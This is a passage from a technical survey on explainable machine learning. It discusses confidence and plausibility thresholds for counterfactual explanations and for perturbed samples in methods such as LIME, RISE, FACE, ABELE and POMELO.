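Requiring a confidence of 0.8 instead of 0.5 more than doubles the change the applicant needs. If one unit of $t$ corresponds to £5,000 of income, the applicant needs about £12,000 more instead of £5,000. The extra distance of 1.39 is the same for everyone, so it is proportionally largest for people who only just missed approval. For someone starting at $t=-5$, it lengthens the change by only 28%.

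In return, the result is less fragile. In one of the diabetes examples from Wachter and colleagues, a changed insulin level gives a patient a risk score of 0.51, barely past the target of 0.5. Suppose the loan applicant aims for a probability of 0.52, but their actual $t$ differs from the planned value by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They would end up below the boundary 44% of the time, compared with 0.3% if they aimed for 0.8.

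Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines*, let the user choose the confidence, then search for the smallest change that reaches it. They report that the counterfactuals were perfectly robust on several datasets. On data about survival after breast-cancer surgery, with features scaled from 0 to 1, a counterfactual with a confidence of 0.92 required a distance of only 0.10. The target $y'$ in the 2017 formula and a method called FACE already allow a user-specified confidence, although they present it as new.

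### Confidence and density as separate requirements

A counterfactual can produce the target prediction but have unrealistic feature values. When Wachter and colleagues looked for changes that would give law students an average predicted grade, one early result included a previous grade-point average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. They warn that a counterfactual must come from a "possible world" as well as be close to the original.

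In *FACE* (2019), Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues handle this with two thresholds, one for confidence and one for density. The method works as follows:

1. Treat each training example as a point in a graph, and connect points that are close enough together.
2. Give each connection a cost that rises with its length and falls with the density of data around its midpoint.
3. Remove connections that represent impossible changes, such as becoming younger.
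4. Select as possible targets the points where the probability of the desired class is at least $t_p$ and the estimated density is at least $t_d$.
5. Find the cheapest path from $x$ to a target.

One demonstration used a confidence threshold of $t_p=0.75$ and a density threshold of $t_d=0.001$. Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate the need for both with a point far beyond the decision boundary, in a region with little data. The confidence threshold would accept this point, but the density threshold rejects it. They also give a practical reason to require confidence, which is that a loan applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation may get the loan but be at high risk of defaulting if the model was unsure about their new situation.

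Every target in FACE is a real example, so the method needs a confidence threshold to keep targets away from the boundary, but not to make them plausible. However, the original tests covered only a toy dataset and handwritten digits. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) found that the maximum length of a connection was hard to set. With a value of 1, FACE found very few paths, and none in some tasks. With a much larger value, a path can become one big jump, which defeats the purpose of having a path.

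Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, show why confidence can't replace the density check. They gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence. They recommend trust scores, which divide an input's distance to the nearest other class by its distance to the predicted class. A score near or below 1 means the input is no closer to its predicted class than to another. Images that a separate outlier detector flagged had an average score of 0.97, compared with 1.32 for the rest.

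Delaney and colleagues then compared three ways of making counterfactuals for misclassified digits. The simplest returned the nearest training image from another class. The network's confidence on these images, averaged over repeated runs with random units switched off, was about 0.93. The second method used a neural network to keep its images realistic, but many were blurry and the average confidence was about 0.67. The third, based on the method of Wachter and colleagues, often made changes too small to see, and its images had almost the same trust scores as the originals. The real training images did best in this comparison, though they differed more from the originals.

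Later work supports treating plausibility and clear class membership as separate requirements for a counterfactual. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that raising the probability of the desired class doesn't necessarily make a counterfactual more plausible. They count a counterfactual as plausible if its unfamiliarity is low, and as clearly belonging to its new class if its ambiguity is low. They report results competitive with leading methods on tabular data, but measuring unfamiliarity and ambiguity separately usually takes an ensemble.

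In *CONFEX*, Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) encountered the problem with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of one. They first required the set to contain only the desired class, using a cut-off calibrated on real data as a whole. In a two-dimensional example, this pushed the counterfactual further past the decision boundary, as intended, but into an area without data. The cut-off is reliable on average for real inputs, but a search can find unusual inputs where it isn't.

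They solve this by calculating the cut-off from calibration examples near each candidate. If there are too few, the method has to include every label, and so rejects the candidate. With the 2% error rate used in their example, a candidate needs at least 49 calibration examples nearby. The local version therefore requires a minimum density of calibration examples, which probably explains much of its improvement in plausibility. Bilkhoo and colleagues report more plausible and stable counterfactuals than competing methods produce. They also note that a certainty requirement cannot shorten the distance to a counterfactual, since it only removes candidates.

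Two methods also treat the conditions separately. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires an ensemble to agree on the desired class, and separately penalises counterfactuals whose estimated density is below the median for the training data. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) multiplies separate scores for class change, distance, plausibility and the number of changed features, so the product is zero if any score is zero.

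### Which explanations tolerate the filter best

A confidence requirement harms counterfactuals least because each describes a single input. The user can see the confidence reached and the extra change needed to reach it, and can also ask for the nearest counterfactual. Filtering harms rules more, but it distorts only a few proportions, which anyone can recalculate if the discarded samples are still available.

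Explanations that compare samples with each other are much more vulnerable to filtering, because losing one side of a comparison can hide a feature's effect. Shapley values with random replacements can probably withstand light filtering if $x$ passes and every subset keeps most of its samples. Linear surrogates probably can too, if the retained samples still vary in every feature. The most vulnerable methods are occlusion and Shapley values that always remove a feature in the same way, because they have only one sample for each part or subset.

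## Other ways to keep perturbed samples plausible

A model's confidence on a perturbed sample depends mainly on how clear-cut its prediction is, and only weakly on whether the sample could exist. Other methods judge plausibility without the explained model's confidence, usually using real data or a second model trained on it. The simplest method resamples whole real records, as Burger did for tabular data, but few photographs or texts have near-copies to sample.

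### Weighting samples instead of discarding them

Qiu and colleagues give each perturbed image $z$ an inlier score between 0 and 1, meant to approximate the probability that $z$ comes from the real distribution. They use this score instead of a threshold because they consider a threshold too blunt and too hard for users to set.

The score comes from a separate network that they train on real photographs. This network has a weight vector for each class, and $h(z)$ is the highest cosine similarity between the image's internal features and any of these vectors. Qiu and colleagues rescale $h$ using the original image $x$ and a completely grey image:

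$$s(z)=\frac{h(z)-h(\text{grey})}{h(x)-h(\text{grey})}.$$

Values below 0 are set to 0, and values above 1 are set to 1. The original therefore always counts as perfectly typical, even if it is a strange photograph. If the network's score for the original is only slightly higher than for the grey image, small differences in $h$ become large differences in $s$.

The inlier score is a kind of confidence, although it comes from a different network. If the vectors for two classes are at right angles, an image whose features lie halfway between them has a similarity of 0.71 to each, compared with 1 for an image that matches one class perfectly. A real but ambiguous photograph may therefore get a low score, much as it would fail a confidence filter.

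For LIME, Qiu and colleagues multiply the explained model's output by the inlier score and fit the surrogate to the result. They reason that the product is the probability that the image both belongs to the class and comes from the real distribution. The problem is that if the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the score is 0.2, the surrogate receives 0.18, as if the model had nearly ruled out a dog. The sample also counts against the other class, "cat", whose probability falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

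A safer option is to leave the output alone and use the score as a regression weight. The two losses are

$$\sum \pi_x(z)\bigl(s(z)f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum s(z)\,\pi_x(z)\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Suppose the model returns 0.9 for every sample, so no patch affects its output. If samples average a score of 0.8 with one patch visible and 0.4 with it hidden, multiplying the outputs by the scores gives averages of 0.72 and 0.36. The patch then appears to add 0.36 to the probability. Using the score as a sample weight instead leaves every output at 0.9, so the patch correctly gets a coefficient of zero.

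*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) describes Qiu and colleagues' method as weighting the samples by the score, but their paper says they multiply the predicted probabilities by it. The multiplication makes more sense in RISE, another method Qiu and colleagues adapted, which hides random regions of an image and adds up the masks, each multiplied by the model's output. In a sum like that, scaling the output is the same as scaling the sample's weight, but in a regression it isn't.

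Their version of occlusion has the same fault as their version of LIME. It measures a patch's importance as $f(x)-s(z)f(z)$. If hiding some background leaves the output at 0.9 but lowers the score $s(z)$ to 0.7, the background gets an importance of 0.27 even though hiding it didn't change the output.

### Mixed results for weighting

Qiu and colleagues tested the adjusted methods, which they call RISE+ and OCCLUSION+, with the Deletion measure. It removes pixels from most to least important and computes the area under the curve of the predicted probability. A lower area is better because it means the explanation identified the pixels whose removal lowers that probability most. The tests used two networks on ImageNet and on Pascal VOC, a smaller collection with 20 classes.

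| Data and explained model | RISE | RISE+ | Occlusion | OCCLUSION+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 0.116 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.152 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.125 | 0.134 |
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.183 | 0.251 |
| VOC, VGG16 | 0.106 | 0.136 | 0.098 | 0.159 |

The adjustment made the result worse in five of the eight comparisons. Qiu and colleagues argue that Deletion is unreliable because an image with many missing pixels is also unlike real data. They therefore multiply the probabilities in the test by the inlier score too, and on that measure the adjusted methods do better in all eight comparisons. But this measure favours the adjusted methods because it uses the same score that produced their explanations.

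They report the largest gains on the 7% or so of images for which RISE returns almost the same map whatever the image shows. On these images, the pixel RISE ranked most important fell on the object 79% of the time for ResNet50 on ImageNet, and RISE+ raised this to 95%. They note that RISE generally returns such maps when the model's output hardly changes, whichever part of the image is hidden. But then nearly all the variation in the new map must come from the inlier score. The map may point to the object because the second network responds to it, which would be weak evidence about the explained model.

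The only quantitative evidence for LIME+ is a study in which 39 people compared its explanations with LIME's for ten images. They preferred LIME+ on all five qualities tested, including trust and understanding, with effect sizes between 0.45 and 0.67 standard deviations. Qiu and colleagues chose the images from those where the two methods visibly differed, so the study doesn't show how often LIME+ helps. People can also judge only whether an explanation looks sensible, not whether it accurately describes the model.

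These experiments did not test the regression weight, so they are not evidence against weighting itself. Its main advantage over a threshold is that it never removes a comparison completely, even if the weight comes from the explained model's confidence. In the three-word example, suppose the four samples with a confidence of 0.7 get a weight of 0.25 instead of being dropped. The surrogate can then separate A and B again, with coefficients of +0.45 and −0.45. C gets 0.08, compared with 0 with the filter and 0.20 without it, so weighting by confidence reduces the filter's bias but does not remove it.

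### A separate model as judge

ABELE, the method from *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, keeps the threshold but applies it to a different model's output. It uses an adversarial autoencoder, which has three parts. An encoder compresses an image into a short code, a decoder turns a code back into an image, and a discriminator rates from 0 to 1 how valid a code looks. To explain an image, ABELE proceeds as follows:

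1. Encode the image and generate many similar codes.
2. Discard the codes that the discriminator rates below 0.5.
3. Decode the rest into images and query the explained model on them.
4. Fit a decision tree that predicts the model's class from the code.

The user can raise the threshold to get more reliable images or lower it to save time. The discriminator's rating doesn't depend on which class the explained model predicts or on its confidence, so a valid image near the decision boundary can pass.

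The discriminator rates the code rather than the decoded image, and a valid code can still produce a poor image. The original tests used codes of only 4 to 16 numbers and images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. ABELE's trees matched random forests better than LIME's surrogates did on all three datasets. For neural networks, LIME was slightly more faithful on average, but its fidelity varied much more between images. Each surrogate was scored on samples from its own method. No test ran ABELE without the discriminator, so the discriminator's contribution is unknown.

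A discriminator can also become less reliable as the generator improves. Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, point out that if the generator succeeds perfectly, the discriminator can only guess. Its ratings would then all be close to 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 would accept or reject codes almost arbitrarily.

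When ABELE was applied to photographs of skin lesions, standard training mostly led to mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image. Every image might look realistic, but a surrogate can't learn which features matter from samples that barely differ. The researchers got usable results by starting with training images of 7 by 7 pixels and doubling their size in steps up to 224 by 224, along with other measures such as adding noise. Even then, the reconstruction error was 0.08 for the most common type of lesion and 0.24 for the rarest, and rare lesions may well be the ones a doctor most wants explained.

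Judges can also check whether a perturbation made the intended change. *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) introduced UnCLE, which uses a large pretrained model to add or remove whole concepts, such as a child in a photograph or a person's name in a sentence. In an evaluation, separate models checked whether the edits met the request. An object detector found that 98.1% of the edited images did, and the rate for text was between 94.7% and 98.1%, depending on the dataset.

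When an edit fails, LIME's string lists a part as missing even though it is still there. If this happens in 5% of the samples where the part should be missing, the part's estimated effect shrinks by about 5%. But these checkers don't test plausibility, so a photograph with the child gone and a smeared pavement in its place would pass. The paper presents the checkers only as a way to evaluate the edits, but they could easily be used as a filter. It also reports that UnCLE improved the fidelity of four explanation methods, including LIME and Anchors, by 56.8% on average. Part of that gain may come from explaining predictions with whole objects instead of image patches.

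### Generating better samples

Samples need less checking if the sampler already produces plausible inputs. *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) replaces LIME's sampler with one suited to the data. For tables, it picks a random training record close to $x$ and adds a little Gaussian noise. If the table has many columns, it first compresses the data to a few dimensions. Botari and colleagues had earlier tried drawing a boundary around the training data and excluding samples outside it, but this works only with few features.

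They demonstrate the idea with a network that predicts how far along a spiral a point lies from its coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$. At the point (0, 8), the spiral runs almost horizontally, so this distance grows by about one unit for each unit that $x_1$ falls, while $x_2$ barely changes. LIME gave $x_2$ high importance because many of its samples lay off the spiral, where the model had no training data. MeLIME sampled near the curve and correctly ranked $x_1$ first. In a test on one iris flower, MeLIME's surrogate differed from the model by at most 0.04, compared with about 0.12 for LIME. Both tests are single examples chosen to illustrate the method.

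For text, MeLIME replaces a word with one that appears in similar contexts, which doesn't guarantee a sensible sentence. Botari and colleagues explained a classifier's prediction for the film review "the movie's thesis – elegant technology for the masses – is surprisingly refreshing". Three of the sentences show how a confidence filter would treat the samples:

| Change to the review | Positive probability | Confidence | Filter at 0.7 |
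|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.71 | Keeps |
| "the masses" becomes "touching masses" | 0.82 | 0.82 | Keeps |
| "refreshing" becomes "dull" | 0.47 | 0.53 | Discards |

The filter would keep the odd sentence and discard the natural one. Both sentences come from a list of the most positive and most negative samples, so they aren't typical. But they show how a model can be confident for a bad reason. This classifier seems to add up positive words whether or not they fit.

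For images, a generative model can fill the hidden patches. Lindl and colleagues compared LIME, which fills them with flat colours, with two methods that use inpainting networks. The older method, LIME-G, uses DeepFill, and their own method, LILI, uses the newer LaMa. To measure how well each explanation located the important region, they cropped the image to that region and queried the model being explained on the crop. Lower scores are better, and a small crop with a high probability scores low. Agreement compares the patch rankings from ten runs, where 1 means identical rankings.

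| Method | Fréchet distance from real images | Crop score | Agreement | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | −1.63 | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | −1.64 to −1.74 | 0.72 | 8.7 to 9.2 |
| LILI | 6.7 | −1.69 to −1.82 | 0.85 | 12.1 to 12.6 |

The older inpainting network produced images further from real ones than LIME's flat patches did, so using a generative model does not guarantee plausible samples. LILI's images were far more realistic, but its explanations improved only modestly. The best crop score was 0.19 better than LIME's, equivalent to reaching the same probability with a crop about 17% smaller. LILI's rankings were also slightly less stable than LIME's, perhaps because the content it generates for a patch depends on which other patches are hidden.

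If inpainting restores the hidden object, the sample is useless, yet its realism score improves. Lindl and colleagues found that LaMa could rebuild three rose hips from slivers of red left at the edges of the hidden area. The image looked real, but the rose hips were still in it, and the model's confidence stayed high. Hiding a few extra pixels around each patch reduces the problem, and a checker like UnCLE's object detector could catch the remaining cases.

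### Changing the whole input

Ademi and colleagues argue that filling patches one at a time can't change things that span many patches. The chance of hiding all of someone's hair at once is small if LIME picks patches at random. Their method, POMELO, therefore lets a generative model change the whole image. One version uses a normalising flow, a network that converts an image into a code and back without loss. It mixes the code $u$ of the original with a random code $u^*$:

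$$\tilde u=(1-\lambda)\,u+\lambda\,u^*,$$

where $\lambda$ is a vector of random mixing proportions that average 0.5. Since every patch changes a little, a string of ones and zeros no longer works. POMELO instead records how similar each patch is to the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, and fits the surrogate to those numbers.

Ademi and colleagues tested POMELO on a classifier that predicts hair colour from celebrity portraits. They used a network's internal features to measure how far the samples were from real portraits. Real portraits that the network hadn't seen scored 413, the flow's samples 398 and a diffusion model's samples 415. Black patches scored 717, farther from real portraits than CIFAR-10 photographs, which scored 640. The patches also biased the classifier towards predicting black hair.

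LIME's default of filling each patch with its mean colour scored 423, only slightly worse than real portraits. This seems to conflict with the results of Lindl and colleagues, but the portraits were only 64 by 64 pixels, so a patch's mean colour was probably close to the colours of the pixels it replaced. How much a generator helps therefore depends on the images and the size of the patches.

POMELO's explanations overlapped more with the areas that people had marked as hair, but it is less clear whether they described the model better. Ademi and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels and filled the gaps in several ways, and each sampler tended to do best when the test used its own filling method. They were reluctant to draw conclusions from these results. The same bias affects many comparisons between samplers, including the adjusted Deletion test of Qiu and colleagues.

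The flow took about 5 seconds to generate 1,000 samples and the diffusion model took 35, compared with 2 for LIME's sampler. Both generators also need the explained model's training data or similar data, which is a bigger obstacle than the slower sampling for anyone who can only query the model.

### Plausible samples can hide which feature matters

No generator that makes only plausible samples can separate two features that always occur together in real data, so its samples can't show which one the model uses. Ademi and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every blond celebrity has blue eyes. The generator would change hair and eyes together, and the explanation would mark both as relevant, even if the classifier used only the hair. They see this as a useful way to find suspicious correlations in the data, and say that POMELO explains the model and the data distribution together.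 But it is a serious limitation for someone who wants to know about the model alone, since even LIME's crude patches could separate hair from eyes.

David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, found a similar effect with rules. GANchors searches for codes whose generated images closely match an anchor's patches, then pastes the real patches over those images instead of onto other pictures. On ten handwritten digits, each divided into 15 patches, the average anchor shrank from 4.2 patches to between 1.6 and 1.9, and precision rose from 0.982 to as much as 0.993.

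The rules are shorter and have higher precision, but David and colleagues acknowledge that much of this improvement may come from the generator. If the fixed patches contain a curve found only in a handwritten 2, every generated image is a 2, and the classifier may predict 2 each time because of parts of the digit outside the anchor. The rule is true of real digits, but it doesn't show that the classifier used those patches.

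GANchors is also slow. The original method took about five seconds per explanation, but the first version of GANchors took 35 minutes. Adding a network that suggests starting points for the search reduced this to about a minute and a half. For larger images of faces, that network produced blurry images that were too alike, so David and colleagues went back to random starting points.

### Depending on a second opaque model

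*Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that using a generator, itself an opaque model, to explain another opaque model makes the explanation harder to trust, because a flaw in it could come from either. Cai and colleagues tested how much this matters with their own method, XPROA, which generates sentences similar to the one being explained.

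They edited each text according to the explanation, for example by masking its most important words, and measured how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. A larger fall suggests that the explanation found words that matter. The explained model was the same in every comparison, a network that classifies the titles of Amazon reviews. The average fall was 0.57 with the generator they had chosen and 0.46 with a smaller version of it. It was between 0.27 and 0.33 with a variational autoencoder, another common type of generator, which is slightly worse than LIME's 0.34.

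The variational autoencoder failed because its sentences had little to do with the original. For the title "stay the hell away from this book", the samples included "where s the new wave". Even a plausible sentence is useless for a local explanation if it is too far from the input being explained.

Cai and colleagues then built XPROB, which has no neural generator. It finds real texts that the model assigns to the other class, and works words from the explained text into them one at a time. For each word $w$, it chooses the position where $w$ best fits its neighbours:

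$$\arg\max_{i\le j}\; e^{-(j-i)}\,P(w\mid\text{word before})\,P(w\mid\text{word after}).$$

The word replaces everything from position $i$ up to $j$, or is inserted if $i=j$. The exponential factor discourages long replacements, and the probabilities come from counts in a collection of real texts. Anyone can therefore trace why XPROB made each sample.

XPROB's samples are less grammatical than XPROA's (one is "love this a story"), but its explanations did about as well. On the Amazon network, confidence fell by 0.61 on average. XPROB was also the most stable method when Cai and colleagues put the same adjective and noun into five short phrases. The similarity between its explanations was 0.89, compared with 0.82 for LIME and 0.78 for XPROA. The comparison with LIME is somewhat unfair, because XPROA and XPROB can also suggest new words to insert, such as "hate". But the comparison between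 XPROA and XPROB suggests that it matters less for samples to be fluent than to stay close to the text and cover both classes.

### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Another approach is to make the training data resemble the perturbed samples. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase and colleagues propose training the explained model on inputs with features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unusual when an explanation method uses them.

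This also gives the model's output on an incomplete input a clear meaning. Suppose a training example keeps its label after some of its features disappear, leaving the set $S$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the usual training loss is lowest when

$$f(x_S)=P(y\mid x_S),$$

which is the probability of the label $y$ given only the remaining features. If the head is missing from a photograph of a dog, the output should reflect how often photographs with the same visible parts show dogs. The grey patches no longer need to look real, because the model has learned to treat them as missing information.

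As with training on noise, retraining produces a different model, so this suits a developer who plans for explanations from the start but not an auditor. Training on one kind of removal may also not help with another, so a model trained on grey patches could still respond badly to blurred ones. ReCalX is a lighter option because it only rescales the existing model's probabilities.

A confidence filter would be particularly harmful for a model trained this way. When hiding the dog's head lowers the model's confidence, as in the occlusion example, the model is responding correctly to having less evidence, but the filter would treat the drop as a fault.

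### Using plausibility and confidence separately

Confidence can still be useful when another criterion establishes plausibility. *LiBaGS* (2026), a method for producing synthetic training data, favors samples on which the model is uncertain, since training on these can improve it most. It rejects samples only if there is no similar real data.

The same division would work for explanations. In the earlier example with two overlapping normal distributions, suppose perturbed samples are spread evenly between −6 and 6, and a plausibility threshold is set so that 95% of real inputs pass. The threshold keeps the samples within about 2.65 of zero, which is 44% of them. About a quarter of those have a confidence below 0.8, so the confidence filter would discard them even though they are among the most typical inputs. Used alone, the confidence filter also kept every sample beyond ±4, all of which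 the plausibility threshold removes.

For tabular data, a simple version needs only a few hundred real records and some way to measure distance:

1. Measure how far each of a set of held-back real records lies from its nearest neighbours among the other records, and set the limit so that 95% of them pass.
2. Generate perturbed samples and discard those beyond the limit, before querying the explained model.
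3. Query the model on the rest and record its confidence, but keep them all.
4. If the surrogate fits badly where confidence is low, generate more samples there and apply the same limit.

Checking plausibility first also avoids the confidence filter's wasted queries. The distance doesn't depend on the model's output, so the model is queried only on samples that pass.

Adding samples in uncertain regions would shift the coefficients towards what matters near the decision boundary. If the user wants the average effect around $x$, each sample's weight should be divided by the factor by which its region was oversampled. For example, if a region has four times as many samples as usual, each should count a quarter as much. LiBaGS doesn't have to preserve this average because it is meant to improve a model rather than explain it.

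Like a confidence filter, a plausibility threshold can remove one side of a comparison, so the surrogate needs the same checks. The threshold may also reject ordinary variations of the application if the real records used to measure distance include few people like the applicant. The user may then wrongly conclude that those variations are impossible.
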